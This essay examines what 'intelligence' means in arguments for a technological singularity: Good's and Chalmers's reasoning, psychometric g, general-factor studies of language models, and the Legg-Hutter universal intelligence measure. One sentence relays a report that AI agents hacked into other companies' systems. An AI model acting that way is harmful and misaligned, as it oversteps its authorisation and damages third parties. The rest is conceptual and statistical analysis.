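# What "intelligence" means in arguments for a technological singularity, and whether computers resemble brains

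## The argument for an intelligence explosion and two objections to it

A technological singularity, in the sense that philosophers mostly discuss, is a rapid rise of machine intelligence far past the human level, in which machines design better machines, which then design still better ones. Writers also call it an intelligence explosion. The idea dates from the 1960s and has changed little since. It holds that once people build a machine smarter than they are, it will be better than they are at building machines, and progress will then continue without them. Whether this would happen depends a good deal on what "smarter" means, and may also depend on whether a computer can do what a brain does.

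### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often cited as 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would outdo people at that too, and it "could design even better machines". Human intelligence would fall far behind, and people would never need to invent anything again.

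The argument depends mostly on the step about design, which holds by definition. A machine that beat every human mathematician and composer but could not improve on an existing circuit would not count as ultraintelligent. Anyone who grants that an ultraintelligent machine exists must therefore grant that it can design machines better than any person can. The definition leaves open whether anyone can build such a machine, and whether the successor it designs would be better at designing machines or only at something else, such as chess. Good also compares the machine with any one person, but thousands of people work together to design a modern computer, so a machine could surpass the cleverest individual and still be worse at design than the industry.

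Good thought the machine would be the last necessary invention only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later quotations often drop. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge includes it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge thought Good had stopped short of the disturbing conclusion that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

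Good's essay discusses brains, but not in its argument for an intelligence explosion. In organism.earth's collection of quotes from Irving John Good, he says computers probably have about a million-fold advantage over the brain in pulse speed, but he thinks an ultraintelligent machine will still need to be "ultraparallel", meaning able to do a great many things at once. Two of the essay's ten sections deal with cell assemblies, a theory about groups of brain cells that fire together. Good used the brain as a guide to building the first machine, but he does not mention what the machine is made of when he reasons about what happens afterwards.

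### Chalmers's premises

Some forty-five years later the philosopher David Chalmers turned this into a numbered argument, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, works with three grades of machine. *AI* is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++*, or superintelligence, lies at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human lies beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

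1. Equivalence: before long, absent defeaters, people will build AI.
2. Extension: soon after AI, with the same proviso, there will be AI+.
3. Amplification: soon after AI+, again with that proviso, there will be AI++.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He is more cautious than the forecasters he cites. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that the singularity would happen by 2021, an estimate he has since dropped.

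A "defeater" is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their existing capacity to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war would be one, and so would a decision not to create them. If AI+ lacked the ability to design anything much better than itself, that would count against the amplification premise rather than as a defeater. Chalmers admits that the distinction is not always clear, because one could class a shortage of resources either way.

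Chalmers supports the equivalence premise partly by appealing to the prospect of simulating a human brain in detail. For amplification, he spells out Good's step as a comparison between designers. Suppose people build a machine, M1, that is more intelligent than they are and therefore better at design. M1 can then design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. Since M1 is itself a machine that people can design, it can design a machine more intelligent than itself, M2, and the same reasoning applies to M2. The resulting sequence rises but can level off (100, 110, 115, 117.5 and so on never passes 120). To rule this out, Chalmers adds the proportionality thesis, the assumption that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

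Chalmers acknowledges that his argument assumes that intelligence exists and that systems can be compared by it. Without this assumption, "AI+" and "AI++" make no sense. He grants that someone might deny that any single property deserves the name "intelligence". For simplicity, he first assumes that some measure gives every system an intelligence value, and only later restates the argument without the word. His three grades do not all require the same kind of measure. Distinguishing AI from AI+ requires only a ranking that includes humans. AI++ requires a way to compare gaps, because it must exceed human intelligence by at least as much as human intelligence exceeds that of a mouse.

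Chalmers also stipulates that doing the same thinking faster does not make a machine more intelligent. He measures intelligence only by a system's behaviour, meaning its outputs. This sets aside the view, held by philosophers such as John Searle, that a machine could act cleverly and understand nothing. They may be right, but a machine with superintelligent outputs would still transform the world.

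### The senses of "singularity"

People have used the word "singularity" for several different things. In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann applied it to the accelerating progress of technology. Vinge introduced its current use in 1983, and Kurzweil's popular 2005 book spread it. Chalmers sorts the uses by strength. In the loose sense, technology changes faster and faster, with unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers adopts a moderate sense between these, which refers to an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

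The strict sense draws on a separate argument about speed, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that designers need two years of work, by their own clock, to double the speed of computers, and that machines of human ability take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years. If each generation is also 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence also exceeds every finite level within those four years. Physics rules this out, as Chalmers himself says, because limits on energy alone would end the series early.

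The objection that nothing grows forever applies only to the strict sense. A moderate singularity can stop at physical limits, provided they are far above the human level. *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers's answer to 26 contributions on his paper, defines a singularity simply as a rapid increase to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones. Disputes about the meaning of "intelligence" matter for the moderate and strict senses, but not for the loose sense, because technology could advance unpredictably without any machine being intelligent.

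### Pigliucci's reply

Chalmers presented the argument in a talk at the City University of New York in 2009, before the paper came out. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher of science who had trained as a biologist, was in the audience and published a reply the next day. The reply is hasty and rude in places, but it brings together two objections: that "intelligence", the argument's key term, has neither a definition nor a measure, and that brains are not much like computers.

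Pigliucci complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ and AI++. He argued that the terms depended on "intelligence", which is notoriously hard to explain and harder to quantify, and that nobody could tell AI from AI+ without quantifying it. According to Pigliucci, when asked about this, Chalmers said that his argument depended on some quantity "G", which he linked to a set of cognitive capacities without specifying the quantity, the capacities or the link.

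Part of Pigliucci's objection is mistaken, because all three grades are defined in the 2010 paper. But each definition uses the word "intelligent", so his complaint still applies to the definitions. At one point he overstates what the argument needs, because a ranking would be enough to separate AI from AI+. His demand for a quantity is a stronger objection to AI++.

Pigliucci's other complaints about the argument's form are weaker. He accused Chalmers of extrapolating from the growth of computing power, but Chalmers denied this at the time, saying in the paper that software is the bigger bottleneck and that hardware trends are a poor guide. Pigliucci also thought the "absent defeaters" clause reduced the argument to the claim that something is true unless proven false. That objection fails once defeaters are limited to whatever blocks an existing capacity.

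The objection about brains started from the record of AI research. Pigliucci held that the field had little to show for decades of attempts, probably because human intelligence may not be algorithmic, at least not in the way that computer programs are. He disclaimed mysticism and took intelligence to result from the activity of a physical brain. When some readers still accused him of believing in a mysterious life force, he added a postscript saying he had meant only that brains are not "directly analogous to computers". He also argued that if computing power were the same as intelligence, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would be vastly more intelligent than Kasparov, when it was only better at chess.

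If the critic is right about brains, that is a good reason to expect delay, but it doesn't block the argument. Chalmers, responding to similar earlier objections from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose, points out that the argument doesn't require the machine to be a digital computer, or to compute at all. If the brain relies on some physical process that programs cannot capture, engineers might build machines that use that process. The critic would also have to show that no artefact could match the brain's results, by the brain's method or any other.

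### Algorithms, neurons and networks

An algorithm, such as long division, is a finite list of exact instructions for turning an input into an output. Anyone who follows the instructions gets the same result, with or without insight. A computer program expresses algorithms in a form that a machine can carry out. Pigliucci worried that people stretch the term "algorithm" to cover any method of solving a problem in a finite number of steps, and that it then "explains nothing" about the brain. He also asked which problem a brain is supposed to be solving.

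A neuron is a nerve cell. It receives signals from other cells, and when their combined effect passes a threshold, it sends a brief electrical pulse along a fibre. A synapse is the junction where one neuron influences the next, usually by releasing a chemical. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, and neuroscientists think that much of learning and memory consists of these changes.

An artificial neural network is a program that uses a simplified version of this arrangement. Each unit multiplies its inputs x₁, x₂ and so on by connection strengths, or weights, w₁, w₂ and so on, adds up the products and an adjustable constant b, and applies a simple function f to the total. Its output is therefore f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by repeatedly measuring how far the network's output is from a target and shifting every weight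 slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

A large language model is a very big artificial neural network trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. It writes by predicting the next fragment of text, adding it to the end and predicting again. Developers train it further to follow instructions and work through problems. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models.

Several of Pigliucci's remarks are now out of date. AI no longer has little progress to show, since language models hold conversations on most subjects and write working software. Some of the evidence of progress is unwelcome. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* relays a Reuters report that the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases of AI agents, models that act on computers by themselves, hacking into other companies' systems. Pigliucci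 inferred from slow progress that the mind is not algorithmic, but progress is no longer slow. The successful systems are algorithmic programs on ordinary digital computers, though their success does not show that the brain works as they do. He was half right that computing power was not the problem. Speed alone did not make machines intelligent, but much of the later improvement came from training larger networks with more computation. Chalmers also misjudged the distance, though less badly, when he wrote in 2010 that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms.

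The disputed term has entered official documents. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits. None of the passages quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* defines the term. An executive order from the same day, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, that covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set, so a program that recommends films would qualify. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new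 definition. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What’s In A Name?* (2026) that the order doesn't specify whether the new definition will be made public.

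## What intelligence tests measure in people

Psychologists have tested intelligence for more than a century and use a quantity called g, the general factor, which resembles, at least in name, the "G" that Pigliucci heard Chalmers appeal to. It summarises a real regularity in people's test scores, but psychologists still dispute whether any single thing in the mind or brain corresponds to it. The argument about machines faces a further difficulty, because g describes differences between people, and it is not obvious how to extend it to a computer.

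### From correlated scores to a general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, which is 0 when two sets of scores have no linear relationship and 1 when they have a perfect straight-line relationship, rising together. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) review earlier work and report an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 across a wide range of human tests. Psychologists call this pattern of uniformly positive correlations the positive manifold, and hardly anyone disputes it.

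Spearman's explanation was that every score depends on a general ability that all the tests draw on, a specific ability that only that test draws on, and some random error. Nobody can observe the general ability directly, so researchers infer it from the correlations using factor analysis, the technique that grew out of his work.

Suppose that scores on three tests, of vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation, all correlate with one another at 0.5, and that they are scaled so that each test has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. Assume also that each score equals λ times a hidden quantity g, plus a part specific to that test. The number λ is the test's loading, which is its correlation with g. If the tests share nothing except g, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings, so λ × λ = 0.5 and each loading is √0.5, or about 0.71. The square of the loading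 is the share of a test's variance that g accounts for, which here is half.

Many studies use a related technique, principal component analysis, which gives a higher percentage for the same data. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. In the example, this is the plain sum of the three tests, suitably rescaled. Its variance is 2 out of a total of 3, so the first component accounts for two thirds of the variance, and each test correlates with it at about 0.82. The percentage is higher because the sum includes the parts peculiar to each test, which the factor leaves out. Anyone comparing the percentages that researchers quote for general factors needs to know which method produced them.

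Spearman's theory predicted that the remaining correlations between tests would vanish once g was accounted for. They nearly did in his own data, but not in larger and more varied data. Vocabulary and reading tests, for instance, have more in common than g alone would explain. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone and others responded by adding more factors. In 1993 John Carroll surveyed decades of such analyses and arranged the results in three layers. His scheme, merged with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn, became the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model that most test designers now use. It has g at the top, some sixteen broad abilities in the middle and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), acquired knowledge, short-term memory, visual processing and processing speed.

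The best statistical evidence for g, the general factor, is that it depends little on which test is used to measure it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites work in which test batteries built independently to measure ostensibly different abilities gave general factors that correlated above 0.95.

### The same correlations without a general ability

The Scottish-based educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in the 1910s that a general factor can appear where there is no general ability. *A gaggle of g's*, a history of the dispute, traces his theory to experiments with dice. In a version with coins, a mind has 1,000 small elements, all equally important and independent, so a person's strength in one doesn't predict their strength in the others. For each test, a coin toss decides whether each element is used, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in the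 elements used. Each test then uses about 500 elements, and any two tests share about 250. Their correlation is the shared variance divided by the variance of a test, 250/500, or 0.5.

This correlation is the same as in the earlier example, so factor analysis gives the same result, a single factor with loadings of about 0.71. The factor summarizes the scores correctly, but no common ability produced them. With ten tests instead of three, only about one element in a thousand would be used in all ten.

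The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007) attacked this point at length in *g, a Statistical Myth*. He simulated 1,000 people taking eleven tests that drew on 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which contributed to every test. One factor described 47.8% of the variance, and a standard check gave no sign that a second was needed. The average over a thousand fresh simulations was lower, at 29%, but still close to the roughly one third that he takes to be typical of real intelligence tests. He also stressed that, as a matter of algebra, a set of tests whose correlations are all positive always has a leading factor on which every test loads positively, whatever produced the correlations. Psychologists tend to accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates with the established ones, so the leading factor is bound to look impressive.

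His conclusion is narrower than his title. He accepts that a single general ability might exist, but compares factor analysis to a stopped clock, which may show the right time but is no evidence of it. He also admits that Thomson's model fits a single factor too well, since real test batteries fail the check that his simulation passed. The philosopher Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, treats the matter as a case of underdetermination, where the same evidence fits more than one theory about hidden causes.

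Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two of the best-known defenders of g, pointed out that some very narrow tests load heavily on it, whereas Thomson's theory implies that high loadings should come from complex tests that use many elements. Some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. Brain damage also sometimes destroys one skill and leaves the rest alone, which is odd if every task shares elements with all the others. These objections count against Thomson's theory as psychology, but they do not restore the inference he attacked, from a strong factor to a single cause. A post on the forum LessWrong, also called *g, a statistical myth*, reasonably argues that Shalizi's case would be stronger with a believable model of thinking that contains nothing like g and fits the data.

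The most likely candidate had appeared a year before Shalizi wrote. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) proposed that mental abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help one another grow. A better short-term memory helps a child learn strategies, and better strategies make short-term memory more efficient. They call this mutualism and borrow the mathematics from ecology. Lakes with cleaner water may also have more plants and more kinds of fish. A factor analysis of such lakes would find a general factor of lake quality, though no single thing in the lakes causes it.

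In the model each ability xᵢ changes over time according to

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other abilities j. The first term describes growth at a rate aᵢ that slows as the ability nears its own limit, Kᵢ. The second is the help it gets from the others, with Mᵢⱼ as the strength of the help that ability j gives to ability i. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends at its own limit plus a contribution from the rest.

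Suppose the limits of three abilities vary independently and by the same amount from person to person, and every M is 0.2. Solving the three equations then gives x₁ = (4K₁ + K₂ + K₃)/3.6, with matching formulas for the other two, and any two of the abilities correlate at exactly 0.5. A table of three correlations of 0.5 could therefore come from one general ability, from overlapping samples of independent elements, or from independent abilities that support each other's growth, and it is impossible to determine which from that table alone.

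Interventions might distinguish mutualism from a general ability. In the mutualism example, raising a child's first limit by 10 points eventually raises the first ability by 11.1 points and each of the others by 2.8, whereas strengthening a general ability would raise all three together. Gignac, in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013), tested mutualism without an intervention. If correlations build up as children develop, g should grow stronger with age, so he compared its strength in 5,200 people aged from two and a half to ninety. He found a weak rise up to the age of about ten, and much or all of it seemed to come from differences in how many subtests each age group took. He counted this as a failure to confirm mutualism but listed important limitations, and the result is evidence against the theory rather than a refutation of it.

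Van der Maas and colleagues distinguish psychometric g, a summary of the correlations between test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain them. Psychometric g is well established, but psychological g remains one hypothesis among several. People who say that a machine could have "more intelligence", and so be better at everything, need something like psychological g, because an engineer can't improve a machine by increasing an index that only summarises how abilities correlate.

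### What g predicts

The usual reply is that g must matter because it predicts how people do outside the testing room. Krakauer lists job performance, educational attainment and health among these outcomes. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Bettina Roth and colleagues statistically pooled many studies and found a correlation of 0.54 with school grades, after correcting for measurement error and for samples with an unusually narrow range of ability. That corresponds to about 29% of the variance in grades (0.54 squared).

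Researchers dispute how strongly intelligence test scores correlate with job performance. From 1998 the standard estimate was Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 0.51. Paul Sackett and colleagues recalculated it as 0.31 in 2022. The estimates differ mostly because of one correction. Employers can rate only the people they hired. If they hired mainly high scorers, the correlation among those people will understate the correlation among all applicants, so researchers adjust it upwards. Sackett's group argued that their predecessors had applied a large adjustment to many studies that did not need it, while other specialists think the new figure is corrected too little. g accounts for about a quarter of the differences in job performance on the old estimate and about a tenth on the new one.

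Neither figure settles what g is, because all three accounts of the correlations are compatible with successful prediction. Shalizi grants that IQ has some power to predict grades and salaries, but he remarks that a score combining IQ with physical fitness and good looks would probably predict success even better, and nobody would suppose that such a score measured one thing. The outcome studies do show that the tests measure something useful, so the complaint that intelligence has no measure at all is too strong for people.

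### What an IQ score is

An IQ score gives a person's rank in a population rather than a count of anything. A test's publisher gives it to a large sample of people, works out how common each raw result is at each age, and converts the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 (about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average). A score of 130 means the person did better than about 98% of their age group.

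An IQ of 140 therefore does not represent twice as much intelligence as an IQ of 70. If the publishers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would have scored about 767 and 300, a ratio of about 2.6 instead of 2. The scale also has no true zero. An IQ of 0 would mean a rank so low that we would expect no one alive to hold it, rather than a complete lack of intelligence.

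The IQ scale also has an upper limit. In a population of eight billion, the highest rank corresponds to an IQ of about 195. A machine that outdid everyone on every question would rank above the whole population, but the test could not measure how far above. This limit doesn't affect Chalmers's AI+, which requires only a ranking. But IQ can't measure AI++, which he defines by comparison with the gap between mice and people, because nobody has ranked mice and people in one population.

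Because the ranking is relative, the publishers have to renew it, which is how psychologists noticed the Flynn effect. James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, pointed out in the 1980s that people kept doing better on old tests. In many countries average performance rose by about two to three points a decade during the twentieth century, although the rise has since stalled or reversed in some. Answers that scored 100 against the norms of 1950 would have scored only in the high eighties against those of 2000.

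Few researchers believe that the average person of 1950 was nearly that dull. The gains were largest on abstract puzzles and much smaller on vocabulary and arithmetic, which suggests that schooling and familiarity with a certain way of thinking raised some skills more than others. The change was also too fast for genes to explain. Within any one generation, the tests rank individuals fairly well, and people who are good at one of these skills tend to be good at the others. But the skills need not improve together over time, so a population's scores can climb for decades without a matching rise in everything that people mean by intelligence.

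### General factors in animals, cars and language models

Researchers have reported general factors in mice, dogs, orangutans and deer. Factor analysis can also produce one from data on things with no mind. Shalizi analysed ten attributes of different car models and found that two factors described 83% of the variance. The leading factor was positively related to price, engine size, weight, horsepower and nearly every other attribute except fuel economy, and amounted to whether the car was big. So finding a general factor in a new kind of system is not by itself evidence that the system is intelligent, or that the factor is the same one found in people.

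Language models have become a popular subject for such studies because thousands of them have results on the same benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers score AI systems. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from a public repository and discarded near-copies, leaving 591. They used twelve tests, covering subjects such as history, ethics, arithmetic and common sense, and tried to match them to four of the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73. The four abilities did not appear as planned, and only knowledge and reading formed a separate group beneath the general factor. An earlier version of the study, from 2023, used 1,232 models, reported a factor that accounted for 85% of the variance and called it g. The published paper more cautiously uses the term "artificial general ability" and leaves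 open whether the models show intelligence or only achievement, meaning skill acquired from training on similar material.

Other studies have used different models and tests. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors instead of one in a small early sample. Kearns (2026) found a single dominant factor in a much larger sample in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single dominant factor, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) found one in tests of creativity. Krakauer tracked the factor across successive generations of models.

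| Study | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One factor, 66% of variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Dominant factor, 72% of the variance that the tests share |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First principal component, 90% of variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% of variance |
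| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | One factor, 81.5% of variance |

The percentages come from different methods, so they should not be ranked against each other, but most exceed the 40 to 50% usual for people. Part of the reason is that benchmarks often contain hundreds or thousands of questions and models do not get tired, so the scores contain less of the random error that weakens correlations. The tests are also more alike than those in a human battery. Ilić and Gignac included no tests of spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed.

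A more serious objection is that the models have things in common besides any general ability. They learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and companies tune them to do well on the same widely reported benchmarks. Later models also beat earlier ones at almost everything, which by itself makes scores rise together. Krakauer tested this last point by removing the time trend from each benchmark. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so progress over time explains some of the factor but far from all of it.

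The other possible explanation for the general factor is network size. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with a network's number of parameters (weights and constants). Kearns concluded that the dominant factor is mostly a proxy for size. When he included parameter count in his statistical model, three factors replaced the single dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

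His own figures make the conclusion doubtful. Before fitting that model, he had rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the way they level off near the top. A version with the rescaling but without parameter count also lost the dominant factor, leaving factors of 41%, 37% and 14%, so the rescaling may have removed it. And when he subtracted the effect of size from each test, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about what psychologists find in people. Size explains some of the correlation, but models of equal size still tend to do well or badly on all the tests.

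Krakauer also argues that the factor is now splitting into separate factors. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. As he acknowledges, the later group had only four models, which is too few to establish a pattern. When he added models one by one to a growing pool, the component accounted for over 90% of the variance throughout. His suggestion that reasoning and recall are becoming less correlated may be right, but testing it would require many more models from 2025 and 2026.

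*AGC-Bench* shows that naming a factor does little to explain what causes it. Its creativity factor still accounted for 76.8% of the variance after the researchers removed the effect of fluid reasoning, and they infer that creativity in models is more than reasoning. They may be right, but removing the effect of reasoning does not remove the effects of model size, training data and tuning, any of which could make a model better at all six kinds of creative task.

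In one respect, the factor in language models is easier to explain than the factor in people, because developers can change a suspected common cause and observe the effect. Google trained versions of its PaLM 2 model at four sizes, and performance over 27 benchmarks rose with size, although not evenly on every test. Scale is a common cause of many abilities in such models, which nobody has shown for any single property of the human brain. But scale is a feature of how a system was built, rather than a mental capacity that the system could apply to a new problem.

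Even a well-established factor in each population would not put people and machines on one scale. Krakauer's scores run from 0 for the weakest model in his sample, Llama 2 70B Chat, to 100 for the strongest, OpenAI's o1-preview, and a person cannot be placed on that range. The loadings come from differences among models, just as the loadings in a human battery come from differences among people. These studies also provide no direct evidence about the skill that Good's argument depends on. None of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests requires a model to design another model, so the correlations among them do not show whether a higher-scoring system would also be better at that.

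## Definitions meant to cover any agent

IQ only ranks people against one another, but AI researchers have looked for definitions that apply to anything that acts, whatever it is made of. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, the AI theorists Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered some seventy existing definitions to see whether they had enough in common to yield such a definition.

The collection contains 18 definitions from dictionaries and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Several contradict each other. Arthur Jensen called intelligence a general factor in all types of performance, while the psychologist Anne Anastasi called it a composite of several functions. One early psychologist included the knowledge a person already has, and another, Herbert Woodrow, included only "the capacity to acquire capacity". Legg and Hutter nevertheless thought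 many of the definitions differed only in wording. They found three common features: intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Their own definition combines these as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They left out learning and understanding because they assumed an agent would need both to succeed so widely.

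This summary is closer to how AI researchers use the word "intelligence" than to how other people use it. Half of the AI researchers' definitions include the word "goal", but none of the 18 collective definitions does; most mention learning, reasoning or understanding instead. The authors accept that it is hard to call any one definition objectively correct, but they recommend theirs as concise, precise and general.

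### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter turned their definition into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They imagine an agent and an environment taking turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. Nobody tells the agent what the goal is. It has to work out what produces rewards, as a dog learns a trick for treats. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and pays the agent for guessing the number of heads. Always guessing one is the best policy if the coins are fair, but a good agent will change its guess if the results suggest that they are biased. The agent's universal intelligence is

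Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, treated as a rule that gives its next action (or the probability of each action) after any possible history. μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to at most 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. The total, Υ, lies between 0 and 1.

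Some weighting is unavoidable, because giving infinitely many environments equal weight would not produce a finite total. The definition gives simpler environments more weight because its authors regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but then gives 58. IQ tests count 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

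The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had devised a few years earlier. At each step, AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in and weights each one by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far. It works through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because measuring an environment's simplicity requires finding the shortest program for it. That would mean running the shorter candidates to see what they produce, but some of them never stop, and no general method can identify which ones.

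Υ is therefore a definition rather than a test. A researcher could estimate it by generating random environments and weighting an agent's result in each by the environment's complexity. A test by the Spanish computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo had already done something similar with letter sequences such as a, d, g, j (the next letter is m), using a substitute for K that also accounts for running time. But Legg and Hutter did not know how a human would score on Υ. Because much of the brain is specialised for human senses, they wondered whether people would do very well compared with some learning algorithms. Until someone finds out how humans score, nobody can use Υ to locate the line that Chalmers draws between AI and AI+, which is the intelligence of the cleverest human.

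Unlike IQ, Υ does not depend on who else takes the test, and a score of 0.4 represents twice as much weighted reward as a score of 0.2. Υ cannot exceed 1, and Hutter later argued from this limit that intelligence measured this way cannot explode.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Kolmogorov complexity uses the language of a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. An invented example shows how much the choice of machine can matter. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze with a 2-bit description and a card game with a 5-bit description, so their weights are 0.25 and 0.03125. Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game, and agent B earns 0.5 and 1.0 respectively.

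- A scores 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.1, or about 0.228.
- B scores 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.03125 × 1.0, or about 0.156.

A scores higher, but on another reference machine the card game might have the 2-bit description and the maze the 5-bit one. A would then score about 0.053 and B about 0.266, although neither agent has changed.

Mathematicians have known since the 1960s that the choice of reference machine makes only a limited difference to complexity. Any such machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so changing machines adds at most the length of that program to any description. In Υ, however, the description's length appears in an exponent, so the 3-bit change to each description in the example multiplied or divided its weight by 8. A translation program of 100 bits could change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

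Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. In one environment they describe, the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, or to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. One can choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, so that every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first move. The original AIXI has the top score on its own machine, but if its first move leads to hell, it scores near the bottom on this one. A related construction punishes every departure from a chosen rule of behaviour, and it can bring any computable agent, even one that does nothing, as close as one likes to the top score. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

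The conclusion is a little stronger than the proof supports. Leike and Hutter say that such machines should count as unnatural, and nothing they prove implies that switching between two ordinary programming languages would change whether a person ranks as more intelligent than a mouse. The original paper had acknowledged that rankings could change with the machine, but expected the effect to be small for capable agents and simple machines. That may be right, but no one has managed to define a natural machine. One mathematician tried to weight machines by how easily they imitate each other, and found that the procedure never converges. Requiring a short translation program from some trusted machine does not help either, because someone still has to choose the trusted machine.

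*Universal Intelligence* has a second weakness, which would remain even if everyone agreed on a machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the ones below that. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters. Designing a computer chip surely takes far more than that to describe, so skill at it would add almost nothing to Υ directly. Anyone who uses Υ to argue for an intelligence explosion would have to assume that an agent good at very simple environments would also be good at engineering. That is plausible for an agent that learns as well as AIXI, but a somewhat higher score does not imply it.

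### No free lunch

Some critics argue that no agent can be more intelligent than another in general. They rely on the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorems concern methods of searching for a good solution, and an example with three boxes shows how they work. Each box is either empty or contains a coin, which gives eight possible arrangements, and the searcher may open two boxes. Whatever rule she follows, she will find at least one coin in exactly six of the eight arrangements, even if she chooses the second box after seeing what is in the first. When all arrangements count equally, no search rule is better than any other.

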